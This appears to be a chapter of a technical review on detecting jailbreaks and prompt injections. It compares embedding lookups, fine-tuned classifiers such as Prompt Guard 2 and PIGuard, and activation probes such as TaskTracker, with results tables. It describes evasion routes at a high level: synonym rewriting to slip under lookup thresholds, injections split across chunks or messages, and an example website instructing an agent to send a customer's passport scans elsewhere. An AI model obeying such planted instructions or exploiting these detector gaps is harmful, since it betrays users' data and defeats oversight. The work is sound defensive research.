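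Ayub and Majumdar first reduced the vectors to two dimensions and plotted them. The malicious and harmless prompts overlapped with no clear boundary, so they expected tree-based methods to do better than logistic regression. The plots were weak evidence, because in the simplest kind of plot, the two dimensions kept only about a quarter of the variation in the data. But the AUC figures for all three models matched the prediction.

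| Embedding model | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| gte-large | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

The paper also reports 87% precision and 87% recall for the best forest. These figures cannot be for attacks alone, because a filter with that precision and recall on this data would have an AUC of at least 0.83, which is higher than the paper reports. All the numbers are consistent if the precision and recall are averages over attacks and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each, and the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. In that case, the forest caught about 56% of attacks and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. In the earlier example of an application with a million prompts and 1,000 attacks, fewer than 2% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

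Ayub and Majumdar compared the forest with four ready-made text classifiers, three of them versions of DeBERTa. The forest had a much higher AUC than the ready-made classifiers, which scored between 0.50 and 0.59. The F1 scores were much closer, at 0.868 for the forest and 0.860 for the best DeBERTa model. But the published figures for the ready-made classifiers make sense only if harmless prompts were treated as the positive class, so the F1 scores are little help in judging which classifier caught more attacks.

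The forest also had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same collections, and one collection supplied 97% of the prompts before deduplication. Classifiers usually do worse on collections they weren't trained on, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found for a related kind of detector. Ayub and Majumdar tested only direct injections and left indirect ones for later work.

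### Lookup against trained classifiers

Two months later, Galinkin and Sablotny at NVIDIA compared the two designs directly. They used 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, four embedding models and several kinds of classifier. Their lookup store held both harmless prompts and jailbreaks, so they could give a new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour or the average label of its ten nearest.

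| Method | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on Snowflake embeddings | 78% | 0.9% |
| Lookup, nearest neighbour | 88% | 3.1% |
| Lookup, ten nearest neighbours | 87% | 4.1% |

The nearest-neighbour lookup caught more jailbreaks than the forest but raised more than three times as many false alarms. In the application with a million prompts, about 8% of the forest's flags would be correct, compared with 3% of the lookup's. Because each method ran at its own threshold, the table doesn't show which would catch more at the same false-positive rate.

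The forest did even better on JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, where it caught 96% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. But most of the jailbreaks in its training data came from the same research project that compiled JailbreakHub. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations from another source, it caught only 19% of jailbreaks.

Galinkin and Sablotny suggest that a general embedding model followed by a separate classifier recognises jailbreaks better than one model trained end to end. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports the opposite. Its best detector of known jailbreaks was a version of BERT, a compact text model, that learned to represent and classify prompts at the same time.

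Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, combined the two approaches. They first retrained the embedding model itself on labelled pairs, pulling attacks towards other attacks and away from harmless texts. They then grouped the vectors of each class into between 4 and 12 clusters and kept only the centre of each, which they call a prototype. If *d*ₕ is a new text's distance to the nearest harmful prototype and *d*_b its distance to the nearest benign one, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, the score is

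e^(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / (e^(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + e^(−*d*_b/*T*)).

The constant *T* controls how sharply the score changes as a text moves from one prototype toward the other. A text equally far from both prototypes scores 0.5.

With retrained vectors, the choice between prototypes and logistic regression made little difference to accuracy. On WildGuardMix, a collection of plain and disguised requests, the prototypes classified 94.1% of texts correctly and logistic regression 94.4%. On WildJailbreak the figures were 95.2% and 95.5%. Retraining the embedding model had a much larger effect, raising the prototypes' accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points on the four collections tested. This suggests that much of the weakness in earlier lookup filters came from embedding models that had not been trained to separate attacks from harmless texts. However, retraining ties the filter to the data it was trained on.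 When Qiu and Li tested their detectors on other collections, the mean false-positive rate was 33% for the prototypes and 47% for logistic regression.

Even 95% accuracy falls short of what most operators need. On WildGuardMix, the prototypes flagged 5% of the harmless texts.

### GuardrailAgent

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) uses lookup as the first of several checks. Its store holds about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from three public collections. The system finds the three entries most similar to a new prompt and blocks the prompt if the match is close enough. Otherwise, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking to detect known strategies in new wording. If the prompt passes, another check compares the protected model's reply with about 900 replies that earlier jailbreaks produced.

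Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on more than ten kinds of jailbreak aimed at three older models. With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, it caught 93.1% of attacks from the prompt alone and 93.9% from the prompt and reply together. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta and the best existing filter in the comparison, caught 72.0%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The two weren't compared at the same false-positive rate, so GuardrailAgent may have caught more attacks partly because it flags more prompts overall. Checking a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for the language model.

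These detection rates are for the whole system, and a lookup alone would do worse. Chang and colleagues measured part of the gap by swapping synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts until each scored below the lookup's threshold or 20 rounds had passed. The lookup missed 232 of the altered prompts, but only 48 of those also got past the language model's analysis.

Some of the test attacks were also closely related to stored ones. The store includes prompts made with two of the automated attack methods in the test, and it draws on a collection of role-play templates that circulated online in 2023. The system caught every attack that used either of two well-known role-play templates. Depending on the protected model, it caught between 70% and 91% of attacks made with PAIR and TAP, methods in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

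One false alarm was a harmless prompt that asked the model to act as a travel guide in Rome and plan a day of history, art and food. It matched a stored "jailbreak" whose published extracts ask for a travel itinerary with a budget, a word count and safety advice. Another prompt asked for a debugging exercise for interns and matched a long prompt that sets the model up as a coding mentor. Chang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to cautious matching, but the store itself is probably part of the cause, since both entries came from the research project behind JailbreakHub. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked 2,674 prompts that JailbreakHub labels as jailbreaks and judged fewer than 1,000 to be general-purpose jailbreaks. Many of the others were role-play stories, harmful requests with no jailbreak, or harmless and borderline prompts. Each mislabelled entry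 in a lookup filter will cause it to block harmless requests that are similar to that entry.

### What a single vector leaves out

Vector similarity reflects a text's subject, much of its phrasing and, with a suitable model, its meaning across languages. It works best against attackers who copy a template and change the details. But a vector doesn't record who wrote the text, so a legitimate instruction and an injection with the same wording get the same vector, and no threshold or classifier applied to the vectors can separate them.

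Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, prefer to detect jailbreaks from signals inside a language model because, they argue, a text's embedding reflects what the text means but not how the protected model will respond to it. They trained random forests on embeddings and set the thresholds so that over 99% of flags were right on their test data. With OpenAI's ada-2 embeddings, the F1 score fell from 0.85 on known jailbreaks to 0.67 on new ones written by a group of language models. At that precision, these scores mean that the forest caught about 74% of the known jailbreaks and about 50% of the new ones. A forest using a smaller embedding model fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, so the evidence against embeddings in general is mixed.

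Length is another problem. Two of the four embedding models in Galinkin and Sablotny's study accept at most 512 tokens, roughly a page of English, so a developer has to split longer text or leave the end unchecked. Even within the limit, one hostile line in a page of ordinary prose may barely change the average. Splitting a document into short passages makes such a line easier to find, but each passage adds another chance of a false alarm.

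A filter may work better on a conversation if it scores more than one message at a time. Qiu and Li tested attacks that spread their instructions over several messages, and counted a conversation as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point. When the prototypes scored each message alone, they flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6% of harmful ones. Scoring everything the user had written so far reduced these rates to 22% and 4%.

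### How a store of attacks ages

A store holds only attacks that somebody has already found and recorded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* states that similarity matching cannot catch an attack whose meaning is unlike that of any stored attack.

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly old examples become less useful, using jailbreaks and ordinary chats dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to classify prompts rather than using a lookup, but it also had to learn from past attacks. A version trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own decisions, with no new human labels, kept the overall miss rate at 0.3%, with 0.1% false positives. They attribute this to popular jailbreaks changing slowly, and warn that the method would fail against a completely new technique. They estimated each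 jailbreak's popularity from votes on a website, so the real rate of change may have been different.

A lookup is easier to update than a trained model, because a new entry takes effect at once. GuardrailAgent adds entries automatically when its check on replies catches a jailbreak that the prompt check missed. Starting with an empty store, it caught 3% of attacks at first and 80% after about 90 attacks. It needed only a few examples to catch attacks built from fixed templates. The gains were much smaller for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary so much that storing one does little to help the filter catch the next. The method also depends on the reply check, because an attack that gets past both checks never enters the store.

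Defenders can also write variations of a new attack before attackers do. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took a few examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model produce 1,000 imitations per strategy, and used them to update several filters. One filter, a logistic regression on embeddings, reduced the success of the attacks, including variants it had not seen. But its effectiveness dropped more on those variants than that of a language model retrained on the same examples. With a single example of each strategy, the retrained model cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

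## Text classifiers trained to recognise prompt attacks

Many of the injection detectors that developers can download were made by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and training it further on texts labelled harmless or attack. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a filter built on embeddings usually leaves the embedding model as it is and trains, at most, a small classifier on its output.

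### From tokens to a score

The starting model is usually BERT or a relative such as DeBERTa. These models read text but do not write replies, and they are small enough to check a prompt in a fraction of a second. In *Domain-specific prompt injection detection*, Hull and Capitella describe fine-tuning one at the security company WithSecure to protect a recruiting application that asks GPT-4 Turbo to pick the best of several job applicants. Their filter checks each CV before the application uses it.

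A tokenizer first turns the CV into a list of token numbers. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, converts these into vectors, and a new final layer reduces them to two numbers called logits, one for each class. If *z*ₕ is the logit for harmless and *z*ₐ the logit for attack, a formula called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

attack score = e^*z*ₐ / (e^*z*ₕ + e^*z*ₐ).

Logits of −1.5 for harmless and 1.5 for attack give a score of 0.953. This is just above the 0.95 threshold that Hull and Capitella set, so the filter would flag this CV.

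During training, a program compares the scores with the labels. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. An attack that scores 0.95 adds 0.05 to the error, and one that scores 0.05 adds 3.0. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It usually goes through the data several times, in passes called epochs.

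With fixed embeddings, training changes only the separate classifier, which can do little to distinguish an attack from a harmless question when their vectors are nearly the same. Fine-tuning the embedding model can move those vectors apart, but it also makes it easier for the model to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes fine-tuning two existing detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, with the same settings for three epochs. Some of the attacks were embedded in Wikipedia text. As Prompt Guard 2 learnt to catch these, the share of harmless Wikipedia texts it flagged rose from 0 to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%. PIGuard developed the same fault, but a classifier trained on fixed features did not.

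### Documents that do not fit

Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard process at most 512 tokens at a time. The example code that Li, Liu and colleagues publish with *PIGuard* truncates longer texts, so an injection after the cutoff never reaches the classifier. Hull and Capitella's function neither truncates nor splits the CV, so a CV longer than DistilBERT's limit, also 512 tokens, would cause an error.

Meta, which makes Prompt Guard 2, advises developers to split long texts into pieces and scan them in parallel. The filter can then flag the whole document if any piece reaches the threshold, but each piece adds a chance of a false alarm. A document of 5,000 tokens makes ten pieces, so a 1% false-positive rate for the whole document would require a rate of about 0.1% per piece. At that rate, even the best PromptShield classifier missed about a third of attacks.

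Splitting can also cut an injection in two, leaving neither half suspicious enough to flag. Overlapping the pieces makes this less likely but creates more of them to scan. A piece can lose the context that made it harmless, such as an article's introduction explaining why it quotes an attack.

### Prompt Guard 2

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as one part of an open-source set of filters for agents, which Meta uses in its own products and services. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their parameter counts in millions, excluding the table of starting vectors for the vocabulary. Liu gives totals of 279 million and 71 million with the table included.

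Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* compares both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 with the first version on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless texts.

| | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Multilingual DeBERTa | Multilingual DeBERTa | Small English DeBERTa |
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Detection at 1% false positives, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
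| AUC, several languages | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Time for 512 tokens on an A100 chip | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

The AUC for English rose by only 0.011 between the first version and the larger new one, but detection at 1% false positives more than quadrupled. Meta credits a change to the loss function, which now combines cross-entropy with a penalty for large negative "energy" on harmless prompts. In the research that inspired this, the energy of a text is −ln(e^*z*ₕ + e^*z*ₐ), which becomes strongly negative when either logit is large. The penalty therefore discourages the model from becoming extremely confident about the particular harmless texts in its training data. Meta says that texts resembling known attacks now reliably get the highest scores, even when the harmless texts are of an unfamiliar kind.

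The training data also grew. It comes from public collections of web text, ordinary prompts and attacks, plus Meta's own synthetic injections and attacks that testers used against earlier versions. Meta doesn't publish the data or its size. Meta also changed the tokenizer to resist attackers who insert spaces or break words into fragments.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the test set is private. Meta says the test used different datasets from those in training. But the first version scored 21.2%, against the 71% Meta had reported earlier, which shows how much the scores depend on the choice of texts.

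Meta also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, with thresholds that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the smaller one 78.4%, and the best competing classifier 22.2%. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the LlamaFirewall research, reports that 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no filter, 3.3% with the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 13.7% with the competitor.

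Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower task than its predecessor. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the first version had separate labels for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in other people's data. Meta found the second label "too broad to be useful" and dropped it. The new version labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to succeed.

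This leaves out some of the injections that matter most for agents. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel website containing instructions for an agent to send the customer's passport scans elsewhere as a step in planning the trip. Such a request may not contain any jailbreak phrasing, and Meta assigns it to a different component, which checks whether the agent's reasoning has strayed from the user's goal.

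As of December 2026, there appears to be no Prompt Guard 3. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta still tells developers to migrate to the second version, and LLM Reference's *Prompt Guard Models by AI at Meta* lists no model newer than April 2025. PIGuard is the newer name for the InjecGuard detector. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* describes PIGuard as the maintained successor and lists nothing later.

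### PIGuard and the word "ignore"

A classifier trained on data where the word "ignore" appears mostly in attacks may flag a harmless question, such as a programmer asking a chatbot whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*. They built a test set, NotInject, to measure it and trained their own detector to reduce it.

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that might lead a classifier to mistake the texts for attacks. To find such words, researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the 113 chosen words, and the results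 went through another automatic check and a manual review. The final set has 113 texts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. They include everyday questions, technical questions and creative requests, some in languages other than English.

Li and Liu ran existing detectors on NotInject, on other harmless texts and on attacks. Their detector appears here under its later name, PIGuard.

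| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first two detectors caught almost every attack but also flagged most of the harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing in NotInject but missed most of the attacks. NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on it.

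Prompt Guard 1's poor result is surprising because it flagged only 2.9% of the harmless texts in the PromptShield tests. Li and Liu may have counted its broad injection label as an attack, which would explain much of the difference between the two results.

PIGuard comes close to GPT-4o's results and takes about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with nearly 8 seconds for GPT-4o. In *PIGuard*, the published version of the research, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a 30.4% relative gain in average accuracy over the best open-source competitor. The earlier version reported a 30.8% gain, from 63.8% to 83.5%. PIGuard still flagged 14.3% of ordinary harmless texts at the threshold used, which is far too many for most applications.

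### How the remedy changes training

PIGuard is fine-tuned from DeBERTa-v3-base. To train it, Li and Liu gathered 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, mostly from 20 public collections. Attacks in certain formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, were rare, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more across 17 formats. They trained the model for three epochs.

After this first round of training, a program gives the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any that the model flags reveals a bias. To correct this, Li and Liu have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens. After a check for hidden attacks, they add these texts to the training data and train a new model from scratch.

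| Training | NotInject texts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections only | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With the 435 extra attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With the remedy, continuing from the trained model | 31.9% | 17.9% | about 75% |
| With the remedy, training again from the beginning | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks made up less than 1% of the data, yet they raised the false alarm rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points. The remedy more than reversed this increase without reducing detection, but only when training started afresh. A standard method for discouraging such shortcuts cut the false alarm rate on NotInject almost as much, to 13.3%, but lowered the detection rate to 65.5%.

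Li and Liu did not train on NotInject, but they made the 1,000 extra texts in much the same way, with the same instructions to GPT-4o-mini and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier learning how GPT-4o-mini writes harmless sentences around suspicious words. The smaller fall in false alarms on other harmless texts, from 18.6% to 14.3%, is better evidence that the remedy helps more widely. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may understate the problem in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

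Checking single tokens can't reveal every shortcut. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) identifies two others, a text's position in the prompt and its topic, and finds such effects in separate guard models trained mostly on attacks too. The false alarms on Wikipedia text are another example, since no single word identifies the source.

Newer guard models do better on NotInject, though several remain sensitive to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. These models mainly detect harmful content, so few false alarms on NotInject do not show that they can catch injections.

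### Contest prompts, copies and disputed labels

Li and Liu's 435 extra attacks show that a small part of the training data can strongly affect a detector. Much of the public data comes from contests where people try to trick a model into doing something specific. HackAPrompt, one of the largest collections, has about 600,000 entries. HiddenLayer, a company that sells attack detection, advises against using it to evaluate detectors because it has no labels and many of its prompts try to make the model print the same boast. A classifier trained on these prompts might learn to detect the boast instead of the attack.

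HiddenLayer checked its opinion by giving prompts from several collections to three language models. The models refused 27% of the HackAPrompt entries and 66% of the attacks in Qualifire. This is a rough test, because a model that falls for an attack doesn't refuse it. Refusal also depends on how harmful a request looks, and many injections look harmless.

Contest entries also include failed attempts, jokes and greetings. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) describes cleaning the HackAPrompt dataset by removing duplicates, the often unintelligible entries from the hardest levels, and very short texts such as "Hello!". The cleaning also removed non-English characters, which leaves the classifier less prepared for attacks in other languages.

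In another contest, participants attacked an email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 unique prompts, because people tried the same text against several versions of the assistant. It is also hard to tell which submissions contained an injection.

Removing exact duplicates from a dataset can still leave many attacks built from the same template. An attacker can put a thousand different demands into one template, producing a thousand different texts from which a classifier learns much the same thing. *SoK* (2026) describes merging twenty public collections, removing exact duplicates and, where possible, separating each template from the demand it carries. Without that separation, the same templates can appear in both the training and test data. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) used the same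 attack templates in both by design, although it found no near-copies of its training attacks in the test data, and 80% of the test data's four-word sequences were new.

Fomin compared 18 collections and found that 10.5% of entries were exact copies shared between collections, all of them harmless. Six collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising the collection. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify the collection was right 96.6% of the time. A detector trained on part of Mosscap, a collection from a password-guessing contest, caught 99.5% of the remaining Mosscap attacks. When Fomin left Mosscap out of training, detection fell to 79.4%. These detectors use a language model's internal numbers as input, but a fine-tuned text classifier can exploit the same differences between collections.

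Developers increasingly use language models to write or label examples, which introduces new errors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test set for injection detectors, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every harmless text taken from public collections. It kept the original labels and did not check them as closely as those in a separate set of difficult harmless prompts.

*Context-Aware* used two language models to label its data and excluded the 5% on which they disagreed. This avoids training on labels that may be wrong, but it removes many of the borderline cases that a filter will meet in use. The detector caught 99.4% of the clear injections in the test, but only one of the six texts labelled suspicious.

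Labels also depend on what their authors count as an attack. The public collection from deepset has 662 entries. HiddenLayer says the attacks in it mainly try to provoke politically biased statements, and recommends using the collection with caution. Hull and Capitella took the attacks for their CV filter from this collection.

### A classifier for CVs alone

Hull and Capitella trained their filter on real CVs, standalone attacks, and CVs with attacks inserted. A narrow filter like this has an easier task than a general one because CVs resemble one another and applicants rarely have an honest reason to give instructions to a language model. The filter does not have to process programmers' questions about warnings or novelists' dialogue.

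Even so, the filter's published results are weak. After the first epoch, it caught 80% of the attacks, and 97% of the texts it flagged were attacks. After the tenth, those figures were 77.5% and 86%. The results fit a test of only 40 attacks and 40 harmless texts, with one false alarm after the first epoch, 13 after the second and five after the tenth. With so few texts, it is hard to tell whether more training helped or hurt.

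The filter also flagged the sentence "This is a test", probably because of its training data. All the harmless examples were CVs, while some of the attacks were short standalone texts, so the model could lower its error by classifying anything unlike a CV as an attack. Hull and Capitella were encouraged that the filter, though trained on English data, caught attacks translated into French, German, Japanese and other languages. But they do not report testing harmless sentences in those languages, and a filter that flagged anything unlike an English CV would also have caught these attacks.

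This might cause little trouble in a recruiting system that accepts only CVs in English, but it would matter if applicants began to send covering letters or CVs in French. A company that runs several applications would also need training data and a threshold for each.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, report better results from training a detector on data generated for particular contexts. The detector missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms on their own test data, and it also did well on outside tests. This suggests that a detector can learn an application's normal traffic and still be useful elsewhere.

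A developer can also fine-tune a general detector on the application's own texts, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard 2. In the *Defusing Explosive Prompts* experiment, the untuned detector caught only 13.6% of attacks at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap in detection but also produced the false alarms on Wikipedia text. Developers who fine-tune a detector should measure false alarms separately for each kind of document the application reads, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for one source is very high.

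## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard process a text separately from the model they protect, so their scores cannot depend on how that model responds to it. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activations as input.

Like an embedding model, a language model adjusts each token's vector through a stack of layers. Many open models have about 30 to 80 layers, and the vectors that come out of each layer are called activations. A token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

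### A linear probe, step by step

Probing began as a way to study models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, which used simple classifiers to find out what information a model holds and where. Researchers later turned the same tool into a safety monitor. The simplest version, a linear probe, works as follows:

1. Run the text through the model in its usual context, including the developer's instructions and any earlier messages.
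2. Take the vector **h** at a chosen layer and token.
3. Multiply each number in **h** by a learned weight, then add up the results and a constant *b*.
4. Convert the sum, called a logit, into a probability.

In symbols,

p(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)).

To train the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the vectors and fits the weights. The model itself doesn't change.

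A probe is the same logistic regression that other filters apply to embeddings, but its input vector comes from the protected model instead of a separate one. An embedding filter gives a sentence the same score whoever wrote it, whereas the protected model's activations for that sentence depend on the text before it, so a probe could score a line in the user's request differently from the same line in an email. However, a probe can use only what the model represents, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style affected the model's representation of who wrote it far more than the passage's label did.

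Probes also add little computation, because the model already computes the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token.

The main restriction is that probing requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs a model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. A developer who sends prompts to a hosted model usually gets back only text, and must either rely on the provider's probes or run a smaller open model alongside the hosted one and probe that. However, the smaller model may not react to an injection as the hosted one does.

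### TaskTracker

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used probes to detect indirect prompt injection. Their toolkit, TaskTracker, checks whether outside text has changed the task that the model's activations represent, a change they call task drift. It does not classify the text as an instruction or as malicious.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email. TaskTracker first runs the request alone through the model and records the last token's activations. It then runs the request and the email together, records the activations again, and subtracts the first set from the second:

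Δ = **h**(request and email) − **h**(request).

A linear probe on Δ estimates the probability that the email contains an injected task. In both runs, the researchers wrapped the input in a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, but they never let it write the list. They chose this wording to concentrate information about the tasks in the last token's vector, although early tests on one model worked about as well without it.

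Abdelnabi and colleagues built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions and other tasks with paragraphs of text, and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The injected tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, but the test data included coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, which the probe was not trained on.

The researchers trained probes on six open models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Every model's best layer gave an AUC above 0.99, but which layer was best differed between models. For Mistral 7B, the AUC rose from 0.70 at the first layer to 0.999 at the last. For the largest model, Llama-3 70B, it peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 at the last layer.

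A harder test used the same questions in both classes. Each question was part of the prose in the harmless paragraphs, as when a writer asks what the capital of France is and then answers, but an instruction to the model in the others. Probes on two early layers did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58. A probe on a later layer reached 0.997, so it must have used something other than the subject of the inserted text.

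The researchers also compared TaskTracker with two text classifiers, Prompt Guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, on their own test data and a private set of about 13,000 texts. The private set included longer documents, several languages, code and synthetic emails.

| Detector | AUC on the researchers' test data | AUC on the private set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | not tested | 0.989 |
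| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

TaskTracker initially did worse on the private set than Prompt Shields, which had been trained on similar texts. After retraining on similar texts, TaskTracker did better than Prompt Shields.

An AUC of 0.996 means that a filter catches at least 60% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum at 0.1%, so these figures don't show how TaskTracker would perform under the strictest false positive limits.

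It is also unclear what the probe detects. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that activations show which instructions a model is likely to follow. As evidence, they had a model summarise 1,000 chatbot conversations, which naturally contained many instructions that the model should have ignored. They measured drift with a second kind of probe, which reports a distance. This distance averaged 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for injected text. For the conversations, it averaged 1.15 with a prompt that only described the text as a conversation, and 0.54 with a prompt that firmly told the model to ignore any instructions inside.

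But in another test, the distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. The probe seems to detect that the model has registered a second task, but not whether it will act on it. *BASIS* (2026) therefore trains two probes, one to detect an injection and one to predict whether it will affect the response. Across six models, the pair detected injections almost perfectly and caused far fewer refusals of texts whose injections would have failed. An operator might still want to log failed injections, since the attacker may try again with different wording.

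### AlignSentinel and instructions that help

TaskTracker treats any instruction in outside text, even a harmless one, as a fault if the model might follow it. That rule is too strict for some agents. For example, a writing assistant may call a grammar checker that returns an instruction to simplify complex sentences, and the user wants the assistant to follow it.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts texts into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with neither. The intended task comes from the higher-priority instruction, which is the developer's system prompt when the text is a user's message and the user's request when it is a tool result.

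AlignSentinel uses attention weights instead of activation vectors. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head computes how much every token should draw on each earlier token. For token *i* of the text under inspection and token *j* of the higher-priority instruction, AlignSentinel collects the weights connecting them into a vector **z**ᵢⱼ, with one number for every head in every layer. In the examples Jia and colleagues plotted, these weights were lower when the text conflicted with the instruction.

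The simpler of two versions averages the vectors over all pairs of tokens. If the text has *m* tokens and the instruction has *n*, the average is

**z̄** = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ **z**ᵢⱼ,

and a small neural network converts it into a probability for each class. The second version passes each pair's vector through part of the network before averaging, so an unusual pattern in a few tokens is less likely to disappear in the average. This takes more work. A tool result of 1,000 tokens and a request of 50 tokens make 50,000 pairs.

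Existing benchmarks contained few helpful instructions, so the researchers used GPT-4o to create a new one. It covers eight areas, including coding, shopping and messaging, with ten imaginary agents in each. It contains about 16,000 user messages for direct injection and 32,000 tool results for indirect injection. They trained on eight agents in each area and tested on the other two.

The table gives averages over the eight areas, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model. "Caught" is the share of conflicting texts that a detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of all other texts that it flagged.

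| Detector | Direct: caught | Direct: false alarms | Indirect: caught | Indirect: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker's method | 73% | 18% | 76% | 20% |
| AttentionTracker | 20% | 1% | 86% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 83% | 13% | 95% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 2% | under 1% | 11% | 0% |
| AlignSentinel, second version | 100% | under 1% | over 99% | 0% |

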